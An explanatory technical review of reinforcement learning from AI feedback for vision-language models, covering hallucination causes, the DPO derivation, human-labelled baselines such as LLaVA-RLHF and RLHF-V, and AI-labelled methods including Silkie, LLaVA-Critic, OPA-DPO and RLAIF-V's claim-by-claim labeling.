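# Reinforcement learning from AI feedback for vision-language models: can model-generated preferences replace human labels?

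## What is AI feedback, and which human work would it replace?

Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) trains AI models on judgements made by a model rather than by people. Researchers first used it for text-only chatbots, and since 2023 they have applied it to vision-language models, which take images and text as input and answer in text. Usually, a labeler, human or machine, picks the better of two answers to the same question about the same image, and training then makes the model more likely to give answers of that kind. Much of this work aims solely to reduce hallucination, meaning statements in an answer that the image contradicts or does not support.

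### How a vision-language model works, and why it hallucinates

Most open vision-language models of 2023 and 2024 have three parts. An image encoder turns the picture into a grid of vectors. A connector converts each vector into the format the language model uses for words. The language model then processes the converted image together with the question and writes an answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. LLaVA, the open model that much of this research starts from, uses the simplest form of this design. In *Aligning Large Multimodal Models with Factually Augmented RLHF*, Sun, Shen and colleagues (2023) trained a version with CLIP's ViT-L/14 as the encoder, a single linear layer as the connector and Vicuna, with 7 or 13 billion parameters, as the language model.

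Text-only models can draw on instruction sets of over 100 million examples, while LLaVA learned to connect language to images from about 150,000 synthetic dialogues. A text-only version of GPT-4 wrote those dialogues from captions and object coordinates, without seeing the images, so some of them describe things that are not there. A model trained to reproduce them learns to invent details. Routine cropping of training images can also do harm, because it may remove an object that the accompanying text still mentions.

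Training a model to imitate example answers can make it hallucinate even when those answers are accurate, because whoever writes them doesn't know what the model can make out in the image. Yu, Yao and colleagues (2023) saw this in *RLHF-V* when they fine-tuned their model on 1,200 long image descriptions from GPT-4V, OpenAI's vision-language model. The fine-tuned model's answers mentioned many more objects, and the share with at least one hallucination rose from 55.5% to 75.3%.

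Models also tend to report objects that are typical of a scene whether or not they are there, such as a person in a picture of a street. Yu and colleagues measured this for the most common objects in four kinds of scene. LLaVA-1.5 hallucinated typical living-room objects in 25.2% of cases across all test images, but in 41.8% when the image showed a living room. The corresponding rates for GPT-4V were 8.2% and 19.4%. These models date from 2023, when human raters found obvious hallucinations in 45.9% of GPT-4V's answers.

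### From a preference pair to a training loss

In one example from Sun and colleagues, LLaVA was shown a photograph of a motorcycle parked at the side of a road and asked the gender of the person riding it. LLaVA answered that the rider is a woman. The correct answer is that no one is riding the motorcycle. Marking the correct answer as better than LLaVA's turns the two answers into a preference pair.

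Real pairs are rarely this clear-cut. After training on human feedback, Sun and colleagues' model answered the same question with a whole paragraph. It noted that the picture only shows a parked motorcycle, then discussed whether the rider might be a man, a woman or non-binary, and ended with a warning against assumptions. This answer would presumably be preferred to "a woman", although it still discusses a rider who does not exist. A preference label records only which of two answers is better, so both may be wrong.

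To learn from such labels one needs an assumption about how preferences arise. The usual choice is the Bradley-Terry model. It gives every answer $y$ to an input $x$ (here the image and the question together) a hidden score $r(x,y)$, its reward, and makes the chance that a labeler prefers answer $y_w$ to answer $y_l$ depend only on the difference between their scores:

$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \frac{\exp r(x,y_w)}{\exp r(x,y_w) + \exp r(x,y_l)} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)$$

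Here $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a one-point lead gives 73%, and a two-point lead gives 88%.

The older route from labels to a trained model is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Researchers first fit a reward model, which gives each answer a score, so that the labelers' actual choices become as probable as possible under the formula above. They then train the vision-language model to produce answers with high scores, with a penalty for moving away from a reference model, normally a frozen copy of the model as it was before this stage:

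$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(y \mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\pi(y \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\big]$$

In this expression $\pi(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model gives answer $y$, the $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ term measures how far the new model's probabilities have drifted from the reference model's, and $\beta$ sets the price of drifting. Without the penalty the model could wander off to answers unlike any that the reward model was fitted on, where its scores mean little. The problem has an exact solution:

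$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

The formula multiplies each answer's probability under the reference model by $\exp(r/\beta)$, and $Z(x)$ rescales the results so that they sum to one. With $\beta = 0.5$, the value Yu and colleagues used, a one-point lead in reward multiplies the odds of one answer over another by about 7.4.

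Computing $Z(x)$ is impractical, because it sums over every possible answer. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to do without it. Solve the last equation for the reward and it becomes $r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$. Both answers in a preference pair belong to the same $x$, so the $Z$ term is identical for the two and cancels in the Bradley-Terry difference. What is left is a loss that contains only the probabilities of the trained model and the reference model:

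$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)\right]$$

Training on this loss is called direct preference optimization (DPO). It needs no separate reward model and no new answers generated during training. Each step raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, and the step is larger when the model being trained ranks the rejected answer higher. Labels that contradict that model therefore affect it most, whether or not they are right. The loss is computed the same way whether a person or another model supplied the labels.

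Most of the work on vision-language models called "reinforcement learning from AI feedback" uses DPO, which involves no reinforcement learning in the ordinary sense. *RLAIF-V* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), which uses DPO with labels from open models, describes the method as widely used for aligning vision-language models. DPO is popular largely because it is convenient. According to *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025), it is much simpler to implement than RLHF and trains more stably.

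### The human baseline of 2023

Two projects with human labelers became standard points of comparison for later work with AI feedback. The earlier one is LLaVA-RLHF, which Sun and colleagues believed was the first successful use of RLHF on a vision-language model. They took 10,000 conversations about images and had their model generate alternative versions of the last answer. Crowdworkers then compared two answers at a time, choosing the one with fewer hallucinations or, if that was a tie, the one that was more helpful or less incorrect. The 10,000 comparisons cost $3,000, or 30 cents each.

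The labels alone did little to reduce hallucination. Sun and colleagues fitted a reward model to them and trained with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. The 7-billion-parameter model's score on LLaVA-Bench, a test of general answer quality, rose from 86.3 to 93.4, but its average rating on their new hallucination test, MMHal-Bench, stayed at 1.8. Longer answers earned higher rewards, and the reward model often failed to detect false statements in them. Sun and colleagues then gave the reward model more facts to check answers against, either five existing captions of the picture or written explanations of the right answer. Together with penalties for length and for wrong answers to questions with a known solution, this raised the rating to 2.1. So even in the human baseline, a model judged the answers during training, and it needed more than the human labels to reduce hallucination.

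RLHF-V, from December 2023, had annotators rewrite the wrong parts of a single answer instead of ranking two answers. Yu and colleagues argued that ranking long answers is a poor use of human attention, because each may have its own merits and errors, and because the preferred answer differs from the other in wording and style as well as accuracy. With rewriting, the original and corrected answers form a preference pair that differs almost only in the facts. Annotators corrected answers to about 1,400 prompts. The answers averaged 64.4 words and 2.65 corrected segments, and 41.2% of the corrections concerned objects, 20.3% positions and 16.5% numbers. Training used a variant of DPO that weights the corrected segments five times as heavily as the rest, and took less than an hour on eight A100 processors.

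The headline result, a 34.8% fall in hallucination, comes from MHumanEval, a benchmark of 146 image descriptions and short questions on which human annotators mark the hallucinated segments. It is the relative fall in the share of answers with a hallucinated object, from 33.6% in the base model (49 answers) to 21.9% (32 answers). The share with hallucinations of any type fell from 74.7% to 55.5%. Part of this second improvement did not come from preferences, since fine-tuning on VQAv2, an older human-labelled dataset of short questions about images, had alone lowered the share to 65.1%, though it did not reduce object hallucinations. The extra weight on corrected segments mattered less, since plain DPO on the same corrections reached 57.5%.

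What the study does support well is the value of a precise label. When Yu and colleagues trained on 2,200 ordinary comparisons from LLaVA-RLHF instead of their own data, hallucination fell more slowly, and 200 corrections did about as well as roughly ten times as many rankings. (Readers may meet another figure for the size of the dataset: *A Survey on Multimodal Large Language Models* (2023) lists 5,700 items for RLHF-V, against the 1,400 in the paper itself.)

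Both datasets are small, a point that advocates of AI feedback have emphasized. In *Silkie*, Li, Xie and colleagues (2023) called human annotation infeasible at the scale they wanted and used GPT-4V as the labeler. But in *MM-RLHF*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) have since published 120,000 comparison pairs with fine-grained human annotation, and they report gains in conversation and safety from training on them. Human labeling at that scale is possible for those who can pay for it, so price and speed are better arguments for AI feedback than infeasibility.

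### From written principles to pictures

The method comes from work on text-only models. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) set out to train a chatbot to refuse harmful requests without being evasive, and without using human labels for harm. They wrote roughly ten principles in plain language, had a model criticise and revise its own answers according to them, and trained it on the revisions. In the second stage, the trained model produced two answers to each harmful prompt, and they used a model to choose, as in a multiple-choice question, which one better fitted a given principle. They trained a preference model on these choices, and it supplied the reward for reinforcement learning. Humans still provided the labels for helpfulness, and crowdworkers compared the finished models.

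That study mixed human and AI labels, so it could not show whether one can replace the other. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues, 2023) compared them directly. The AI labeler, a large version of Google's PaLM 2, read a text with two candidate answers and gave a probability for each being the better one. Because models tend to favour an answer for its position, the labeler did this twice, with the order reversed, and the researchers averaged the results. On summarisation, human raters preferred the model trained on AI labels to the starting model 71% of the time, and the model trained on human labels to the starting model 73% of the time. When raters compared the two trained models directly, they preferred each about equally. Results for helpful dialogue were similar. For harmless dialogue, the model trained on AI labels did better, with 88% of its answers judged harmless, against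 76% for the model trained on human labels.

On summaries, the reward model trained on AI labels predicted human choices less accurately than the one trained on human labels (74.2% against 79.3%), but the final models still tied. Agreement with people is therefore an imperfect guide to how useful a labeler will be.

Lee and colleagues estimated that an AI label cost 6 cents and a human label 67 cents at 2023 rates, excluding the cost of training annotators. They based the human figure on a commercial price list. Sun and colleagues paid less than half of 67 cents for each human comparison of answers about images, so the price advantage of AI labels may be closer to fivefold than tenfold, though the two tasks differ.

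A statistical review, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), describes AI feedback as replacing the probability that a person prefers one answer with the probability that a model does. The outcome then depends on how close the two probabilities are and how the difference affects training. *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025) characterises human feedback as "high-noise, low-bias" and AI feedback as the reverse. Noise averages out over many pairs, but bias, a systematic error that recurs for the same kind of answer or image, does not, and training on more labels of the same kind reinforces it.

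Images make such errors more likely. A model that judges image descriptions has to interpret the image correctly first, whereas one that judges summaries has the complete source in a form it handles well. The image judge is also prone to the same hallucinations it is supposed to catch. Yu and colleagues recognized this difficulty in *RLHF-V* and put off collecting preferences from models until "more trustworthy and capable" ones were available.

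*Beyond Hallucinations* (November 2023) applied DPO to pairs of one hallucinated and one accurate answer, after GPT-4 had rewritten both in a consistent style, according to *Mitigating Object Hallucinations via Sentence-Level Early Intervention* (2025). Whether this counts as AI feedback depends on the definition, and the comparison in *RLAIF-V* lists its feedback as rule-based. Silkie (December 2023) is a clear case, since GPT-4V received the image and graded the answers.

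### Three jobs that go by one name

"Human labels" can mean three kinds of work, and a model's success at one is little evidence that it can do the others. One is checking facts against the image, such as whether anyone is sitting on a motorcycle. The answer doesn't depend on the labeler's taste. The annotators for RLHF-V did almost only this kind of checking, and a model with good enough vision could in principle do it as well as a person.

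Judging whether an answer is accurate is different from judging whether it is what people want. If two answers are both accurate, but one is a single sentence and the other a paragraph with background, which is better depends on who is asking and why. A model can only estimate that from what it has learned about people. Crowdworkers for LLaVA-RLHF answered separate questions about the picture and about helpfulness, although a single reward model then learned from both. Constitutional AI replaced human judgements of harm with a model's, but people had written the principles behind those judgements.

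People also provide the standard for judging the results. Lee and colleagues relied on human raters to compare the finished models before concluding that AI labels matched human ones. Four benchmarks are the main measures of hallucination in vision-language models, and they depend on people to different degrees. MHumanEval uses human annotators directly. Object HalBench checks the objects named in detailed image descriptions against the annotated objects in the COCO photo collection. It reports the share of descriptions with a false object and the share of object mentions that are false. AMBER, by Wang, Wang and colleagues (2023), scores free descriptions and answers to yes/no questions about the existence, attributes and relations of objects, without using a language model as judge.

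MMHal-Bench uses GPT-4 to rate answers to 96 open questions about images. In the original version, GPT-4 had no access to the image and compared each answer with a human-written one and a list of objects in the picture. Sun and colleagues found that GPT-4's ratings matched human judgments in 94% of cases on the answers of two models, but they concede that short or evasive answers can score high. Yu and colleagues, in *RLHF-V*, found GPT-4 unreliable at detecting hallucinations on this benchmark because the reference annotations were incomplete, so they had people count the hallucinations instead.

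Object HalBench is limited to common objects. It is based on a metric from *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning* (2018). In 2024, *RLAIF-V* described this type of error as mostly eliminated, but the metric is still used, for instance in *Not Blind but Silenced* (2026).

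## What is gained and lost when a stronger model gives the labels?

AI feedback can come from a model that reads images better than the model being trained. Researchers call the stronger model the teacher and the model that learns from it the student. To train Silkie, Li and colleagues used GPT-4V as the teacher and Qwen-VL-Chat, an open model with 7 billion parameters, as the student.

### From 80,000 instructions to Silkie

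Li and colleagues collected 80,258 instructions for about 65,000 images from nine existing datasets. More than half are general questions that GPT-4 or ChatGPT wrote from text descriptions of the images. The rest include questions about text in pictures, questions about medical images, and deliberately misleading questions. For every instruction, they drew four models at random from a pool of 12, which included GPT-4V and Qwen-VL-Chat, and collected one answer from each.

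GPT-4V then received the image, the instruction and the four answers. It rated each answer from 1 to 5 for helpfulness, visual faithfulness (whether the answer matches the image) and ethical considerations (whether it is offensive, biased or harmful), and gave a reason for each score. Four answers form six pairs, and every pair with unequal average scores became a preference pair for DPO, with the higher-scoring answer preferred. The dataset is called VLFeedback. *VLFeedback* (Li, Xie and colleagues, 2024) describes a later version with 82,400 instructions and 399,400 pairs.

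Because the scores are averaged, a less accurate answer can win. Nearly every answer scored close to 5 on ethical considerations, so the ranking depended on helpfulness and faithfulness, which counted equally. An answer with 5 for helpfulness and 3 for faithfulness beats one with 3 and 4, although it matches the picture less well. Scores on these two scales were also distributed similarly, and Li and colleagues suspect that how helpful an answer seemed influenced GPT-4V's rating of its accuracy.

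GPT-4V also graded its own answers, which averaged 4.70, while the next-best model's averaged 3.98. If the models were drawn evenly, GPT-4V's answer appears for about a third of the instructions, and with that lead it would usually have been the preferred one. About five in six pairs contain no answer from the student. Silkie therefore learned from both GPT-4V's judgments of other models and GPT-4V's own answers.

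Silkie beat Qwen-VL-Chat on all four benchmarks in the original study. On MME, a broad test of image understanding, perception rose from 1440.5 to 1539.6 and cognition from 362.5 to 397.1. On MM-Vet, which uses open questions that combine several skills, the score rose from 45.7 to 49.9. The relative gain was smallest on MMHal-Bench, a hallucination test, where the rating rose from 2.89 to 3.02 out of 6. Within MME, Silkie improved most at tasks such as reading text in images and reasoning about code, and less at recognising colours and positions.

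To find out whether GPT-4V's scores mattered, Li and colleagues also trained the student on pairs chosen by simple rules. Always preferring the longest answer made the student worse on every test. Always preferring GPT-4V's answer raised the perception score slightly but lowered the cognition score and the MMHal-Bench rating. When they repeated the second experiment for the 2024 paper, the perception score dropped from 1439.1 to 1210.0 because the student wrote detailed answers and ignored the format the test required. GPT-4V's scores evidently contained information beyond how long an answer was and which model wrote it.

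Fine-tuning Qwen-VL-Chat directly on GPT-4V's answers, without preferences, produced higher scores than those of Silkie, which learned from GPT-4V's preferences, on MME perception (1582.5 against 1539.6) and MM-Vet (50.7 against 49.9). But it lowered the model's scores on MathVista and MMMU, two tests of reasoning about images, while preference training raised both. Whether imitation or preference training is better therefore depends on which abilities the student model needs to learn.

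### Checks against people, and the price

In 2023, three annotators compared 100 pairs of answers under the same guidelines as GPT-4V and agreed with it 83.1% of the time on average. For the 2024 paper, Li and colleagues used 200 pairs and found 76% agreement, the same rate at which people agreed with each other. On another 200 pairs, from prompts meant to provoke harmful answers, people agreed with GPT-4V 71% of the time and with each other 69% of the time. The drop from 83.1% to 76% may be due to chance, since the margin of error for samples this size is six or seven points either way. In some of the disagreements, GPT-4V had misread the image, which is the kind of mistake a labeler is supposed to catch in the answers.

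Li and colleagues also compared 1,400 pairs from VLFeedback with the 1,400 human corrections in RLHF-V. The AI-labelled pairs improved perception and MM-Vet scores but barely changed the MMHal-Bench score. The human corrections reduced hallucination on MMHal-Bench but lowered the cognition and MM-Vet scores. Li and colleagues attribute this to the narrow scope of RLHF-V, which is plausible. If so, the result reflects the choice of questions and is little help in deciding who should label the answers. A fair test would have people and GPT-4V label the same pairs. The sample was also too small to show how well VLFeedback works. In the 2024 scaling test, the data made almost no difference until Li and colleagues used about a fifth of it, and 1,400 instructions are less than 2%.

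The first argument for using a stronger labeler is that it perceives images more accurately. GPT-4V hallucinated far less than LLaVA-1.5 in tests by Yu and colleagues, so it should catch many errors that a weaker model would miss.

Labels from a stronger model are also cheaper than human labels. Scoring four answers to an instruction on three scales cost about $0.004, or roughly $330 for all 82,400 instructions. Li and colleagues put this at a forty-fifth of the human cost, although the $0.50 per human-labelled sample in their own table implies that human labels cost 125 times as much. The 30 cents that Sun and colleagues reported paying is 75 times as much. Each scored instruction can also yield six pairs, while a human comparison yields one.

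Cheap labels also make it practical to cover more kinds of question. The 2024 version of VLFeedback includes prompts designed to provoke unsafe answers. These prompts are too few to affect safety when mixed with the rest of the data, but training on them alone raised the student's average safety score from 5.71 to 7.19, with no loss in perception.

### Using the teacher to build a cheaper labeler

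Later projects use the teacher for something other than scoring. *Detecting and Mitigating Hallucination in Large Vision Language Models* (Xiao, Huang and colleagues, 2024) uses the teacher's annotations to train an open hallucination detector. The student wrote image descriptions and answers to reasoning questions, and the teacher marked each sentence with the type of any hallucination (object, attribute or relationship), a reason, and a severity from 1 for a minor detail to 3 for an error that changes how a reader understands the scene. For the reasoning questions, the teacher was GPT-4V, which was given the image. For the descriptions, it was GPT-4, which worked from the objects, attributes and positions listed in Visual Genome, an annotated image collection. In that half of the data, the extra accuracy came from existing annotations as much as from the stronger model.

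The detector then takes over. It finds the hallucinations in a new answer, and LLaVA rewrites the answer without them. The rewritten and original versions form a preference pair. The method is called HSA-DPO, for hallucination severity-aware DPO, and it changes the loss by one factor:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - S \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right]\right)$$

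$S$ is the severity of the rejected answer's hallucinations, averaged over all its sentences, so training pushes worse answers down more strongly. A six-sentence answer with one major error has $S = 0.5$, which means the rejected answer counts for half as much as in ordinary DPO. Xiao and colleagues report that the share of descriptions with a false object on Object HalBench fell by 76.3% relative to the base model. Their detector also outperformed GPT-4V at finding hallucinations on MHaluBench, so a specialised student can outperform its teacher at this one task.

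In *LLaVA-Critic*, Xiong, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained an open model to be a general judge. About 73,000 of their 113,000 training examples are single answers that GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model, scored and commented on. Another 25,000 are pairs from VLFeedback, including 5,000 ties. The remaining 15,000 are pairs from LLaVA-RLHF and RLHF-V. Humans chose the preferred answer in these pairs and GPT-4o wrote the reasons, so about one example in seven relies on a human preference.

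LLaVA-Critic labels data by comparing several of the student's answers in pairs, judging each pair in both orders. The answer with the best overall record becomes the preferred one, and the one with the worst becomes the rejected one. Xiong and colleagues report better results from these labels than from LLaVA-RLHF's reward model, which was trained on human labels. But LLaVA-Critic was trained on the grading prompts of seven benchmarks, including MMHal-Bench, so a student that learns to score well with it may also be learning what scores well with the benchmark's grader.

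Newer closed models can also check older preference data. *Beyond Seeing* (Alqahtani, Alharthi and Behzad, 2026) showed 8,386 published HSA-DPO pairs to Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite and GPT-4o-mini, and kept a pair if either judge approved it. The judges passed 7,818 pairs and rejected 568. LLaVA was then used to try to repair the preferred answers in the rejected pairs, and GPT-4.1-mini accepted 244 of the repairs. Adding two worked examples to the judges' prompt more than doubled the number of rejected pairs, from 568 to 1,254. The images and answers had not changed, so the labels depend a good deal on how the prompt is written.

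The checking made little difference. On Object HalBench, the share of descriptions with a false object fell from 53.00% to 36.00% with the checked pairs, and to 37.67% with ordinary DPO on the unchecked pairs. If the test used the usual 300 descriptions, the two results differ by five descriptions. The version with two worked examples did worse, at 40.33%. Alqahtani and colleagues also changed the loss to require a larger gap between the two answers when the error is more serious, but with their settings even the most serious error makes the first training step only about 2.5% larger. They ran each variant once, did not have people audit the labels, and do not claim that the judging caused the gain.

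### What depends on the teacher

The price advantage shrinks as the teacher's task grows. Xiao and colleagues count annotation by both proprietary models and human experts as expensive. They wanted an explanation and a severity for every faulty sentence, which is a larger task than the one priced at $0.004 per instruction.

As Alqahtani and colleagues note, a hosted model's judgements can depend on its version as well as on the prompt and the acceptance rule, so other researchers may be unable to reproduce the labels. Researchers can access an open judge such as LLaVA-Critic directly, but most of the judgements it was trained on came from closed models. If GPT-4V gives higher scores to long answers that contain errors, a risk that Li and colleagues list among their limitations, a judge trained on its scores will probably do the same.

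A more basic problem is that a stronger model may not exist. GPT-4V could lift Qwen-VL-Chat towards its own level, but in 2023 no model was an obvious candidate to do the same for GPT-4V. Whoever trains the best available model always has this problem. The detector from Xiao and colleagues suggests a partial solution, since a labeler with extra information, such as a list of the objects in the picture, can label more accurately than its general ability would allow. This solution is limited because most images don't come with such a list.

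### Can a student learn what it cannot see?

Labels from a stronger model may also teach the student to hallucinate. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Online Self-Calibration Against Hallucination in Vision-Language Models*, argue that a strong teacher describes small or indistinct things that the student cannot make out. Because the student cannot link those words to anything in the image, it might learn that descriptions of a certain kind of room tend to mention a lamp, and then mention one whether or not it sees it. They call this the supervision-perception mismatch.

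They tested the idea by fine-tuning LLaVA-1.5-7B on 2,500 to 10,000 detailed image descriptions written by Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct, a much newer open model. With 10,000, the share of LLaVA's AMBER descriptions containing a hallucination doubled, from 31.2% to 62.7%. On POPE, which asks yes/no questions about whether an object is present, LLaVA fell below its original score at every dataset size, and fell further with more data. Fine-tuning on LLaVA's own descriptions left the AMBER figure almost unchanged, at 30.6%.

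The doubling overstates the effect, because the share of object mentions that were false rose much less, from 7.6% to 9.2%. If each mention has the same independent chance of being wrong, the original figures imply just under five mentions per description and the new ones about ten. At the old length, the higher error rate would have raised the share of faulty descriptions only to about 37%. On this rough estimate, most of the increase occurred because the student had learned to write longer descriptions, like the model that Yu and colleagues fine-tuned on GPT-4V's descriptions. The decline on POPE is better evidence for the mismatch, because length cannot explain it.

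More importantly for AI feedback, this experiment involved no preferences. The teacher wrote the text and the student imitated it. A teacher that only chooses between two of the student's own answers cannot introduce a detail that the student would never mention. It can still reward guessing if the student guesses right about the lamp and the teacher, which can see the lamp, prefers that answer. The experiment doesn't test whether this happens often enough to matter.

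Chen and colleagues' remedy needs no teacher. They noticed that LLaVA may describe a clock that isn't there and yet answer "no" when asked whether there is a clock. On 500 images, deleting objects from the descriptions when LLaVA answered "no" about them lowered the share of descriptions with a false object from 49.0% to 36.0%. Their method, online self-calibration (OSCAR), uses the same kind of check while the student generates a description. The student generates several candidates for the next sentence, and a search scores each one by the student's confidence that it mentions no absent object. The search also completes the description from that point and scores the whole, so a harmless-looking sentence that tends to lead to errors gets a lower score. The best and worst branches become preference pairs for DPO, and the process repeats with the updated student.

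After three rounds, the AMBER figure fell from 31.2% to 17.2%. The student's calibration also relied on human annotations, because a complete description received no reward if it mentioned an object missing from COCO's human annotations. In a one-round test on Object HalBench, the student's own checks and the search lowered the share of descriptions with a false object only from 49.0% to 45.6%. Adding the score for complete descriptions, with its COCO check, lowered it to 32.0%. Object HalBench also uses COCO annotations, so the training rewarded much the same thing that the test measured. However, the improvement on AMBER, which has its own annotated images, shows that the effect was not confined to that test.

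### Correcting the student's own answers

Yang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via DPO*, kept the teacher and examined a different possible fault, how DPO handles text that the student is unlikely to write. They call an answer on-policy if the student, before DPO, gives it more than a negligible probability. This is looser than the usual definition, which requires the student to have produced the answer. A teacher's rewrite often doesn't meet even the looser definition.

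DPO teaches such answers poorly because its loss depends on the relative change in an answer's probability. Suppose training makes a 100-token correction $10^{20}$ times more likely. That is only a factor of about 1.6 per token, so the student may still never write it. But with $\beta = 0.1$ and the rejected answer's probability unchanged, the pair's weight in further training steps has already dropped to a fiftieth of its starting value, so the student learns little more from it. Yang and colleagues claim that DPO can never teach an answer with near-zero probability, which is strictly true only in the limit as that probability approaches zero. Their measurements support the practical point, because ordinary DPO left the student's probabilities almost unchanged on 200 heavily corrected answers.

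On-Policy Alignment DPO (OPA-DPO) begins with answers from the student. Using the image and a reference answer, GPT-4V rates each sentence for hallucination and makes minimal corrections to the faulty ones. The student then learns to imitate both the corrected and the reference answers, which makes them likely enough for DPO to work on. DPO starts from this updated student and uses the student's original answers as the rejected ones. Further loss terms keep the student from ignoring the image, by comparing the real image with a partly masked one, and keep the probability of the preferred answers from falling.

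The table shows the effect on AMBER for LLaVA-1.5-7B. The figures for Qwen3-VL's descriptions and for self-calibration come from Chen and colleagues, and the rest come from Yang and colleagues. The two groups measured slightly different starting values.

| Training | Descriptions with a hallucination | Annotated objects mentioned |
|---|---|---|
| Imitating 10,000 descriptions by Qwen3-VL | 31.2% → 62.7% | not given |
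| Self-calibration, three rounds | 31.2% → 17.2% | 49.6% → 45.7% |
| Imitating corrected and reference answers | 34.7% → 23.2% | 51.6% → 52.8% |
| DPO on those answers without imitation | 34.7% → 22.6% | 51.6% → 48.0% |
| Imitation, then DPO (OPA-DPO) | 34.7% → 11.6% | 51.6% → 47.9% |

Imitating a stronger model's text clearly reduced hallucination in the study that used GPT-4V's corrections, which started from what the student had written and mostly removed or replaced claims. Hallucination got much worse in the other study, where the student imitated new, highly detailed descriptions from Qwen3-VL. A strong teacher seems to do harm when it sets the level of detail. The studies differ in other ways, so a direct test would have the same teacher both describe the images and correct the student's descriptions of them.

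OPA-DPO also made the student more cautious, so it mentioned fewer of the objects that were in the picture. Yang and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between credibility and detail. Self-calibration had the same side effect. Silkie, with its emphasis on helpfulness, instead increased its coverage of such objects from 53.2% to 55.8%, according to figures that Yang and colleagues quote from earlier work, but its share of descriptions with a hallucination fell only from 31.0% to 29.0%.

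OPA-DPO needed only 4,800 training examples, but that count excludes the earlier AI feedback used to select its reference answers, which are the preferred answers from the RLAIF-V dataset. In the same comparison, the RLAIF-V model, trained on 16,000 examples with feedback from the open model LLaVA-NeXT, hallucinated in 16.2% of its AMBER descriptions, against 11.6% for OPA-DPO. However, the RLAIF-V model scored higher on MMHal-Bench, with 3.00 against 2.83, without GPT-4V correcting its answers.

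## How can an open model of similar strength give usable labels?

A labeler that describes images no better than the model being trained cannot help by writing better descriptions. In *RLAIF-V*, Yu and colleagues therefore gave their labelers, open models available in early 2024, the much smaller task of answering yes-or-no questions about single facts. A count of the answers determines which of two responses is labeled as preferred. Yu and colleagues call this claim-by-claim labeling "divide-and-conquer".

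They used it in two settings. In one, LLaVA-NeXT with 34 billion parameters labels the answers of LLaVA-1.5 with 7 billion, and in the other, OmniLMM, with 12 billion, labels its own answers. Only in the second are the labeler and the labeled model equally strong. LLaVA-NeXT is nearly five times the size of the model it labels, though its lead at yes-or-no questions is probably modest. *Feedback-Driven Vision-Language Alignment with Minimal Human Supervision* (Giannone, Li and colleagues, 2025) lists F1 scores (a combination of precision and recall, at most 100) on POPE of 87.7 for the 34-billion-parameter LLaVA-NeXT and 86.0 for the 13-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5.

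### Why one claim is easier to check than a whole answer

A labeler can check a single claim about an image with one comparison, but to grade a whole paragraph it has to find every factual statement, compare each one with the image, keep track of the errors and weigh them against the answer's merits, all in one judgement. Yu and colleagues argue that the structure of a long answer also makes the wrong passages harder to recognise.

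A yes-or-no question also leaves the labeler little room to invent anything, because the labeler only chooses between two words instead of writing a critique that could contain hallucinations. Jing and Du (2024) rely on the same argument in *FGAIF* when they use LLaVA-1.5 as a checker despite its hallucinations. The argument also fits an example from Chen and colleagues, in which LLaVA described a clock that wasn't there and then denied its presence when asked.

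The argument holds only for a labeler that can answer "no". In Jing and Du's results, the original 7-billion-parameter LLaVA answers "yes" to 99.2% of the questions on POPE and is right about half the time, as it would be if it always answered "yes". Such a labeler would accept nearly every claim, so almost all answers would tie and there would be hardly any preference pairs to train on.

A labeler with a moderate error rate can still rank answers fairly well. Suppose two answers contain eight claims each, and one is correct while the other has two false claims. If the labeler judges each claim correctly 85% of the time and its errors are independent, choosing the answer with fewer rejected claims is right in 89% of the cases where the counts differ. With one false claim instead of two, the figure is 75%. The calculation doesn't hold if the errors are systematic, for instance if the labeler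 mistakes every round window for a clock.

### From an answer to a score

The labelling starts with several answers that the trained model has given to the same question, all sampled with the same settings so that they differ little in style. A text-only language model then splits each answer into claims, using a prompt that specifies self-contained factual sentences and excludes subjective statements. From "the clock reads around 11:20 and gives the square a charming air", it should extract only the time. Yu and colleagues fine-tuned the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 for this task on 2,000 examples from the 70-billion-parameter version. Collecting the examples and fine-tuning the model took less than two hours in total on eight A100 processors.

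The same small model turns each claim into a question, such as "Does the clock read around 11:20?" It must keep the tense and any negations, and add nothing. Keeping negations could make the answers ambiguous. "No one is sitting on the motorcycle" becomes something like "Is no one sitting on the motorcycle?", and in ordinary English, answering "no" can mean either that someone is or that no one is.

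The labeler then receives the image and the question. Instead of reading its written reply, Yu and colleagues take the probabilities it gives to "yes" and to "no" as the first word, ignoring capital letters. If "no" is more probable, the labeler has rejected the claim. The score of an answer $y$ with claims $c_1, \dots, c_m$ is the number of rejected claims with a minus sign:

$$S(y) = -\,n_{\text{rej}}, \qquad n_{\text{rej}} = \big|\{\,i : p_{\text{no}}(c_i) > p_{\text{yes}}(c_i)\,\}\big|$$

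Any two answers with different scores can form a preference pair, with the higher-scoring answer preferred. To save computing time, Yu and colleagues keep at most two randomly chosen pairs for each question. They say this reduces performance only slightly.

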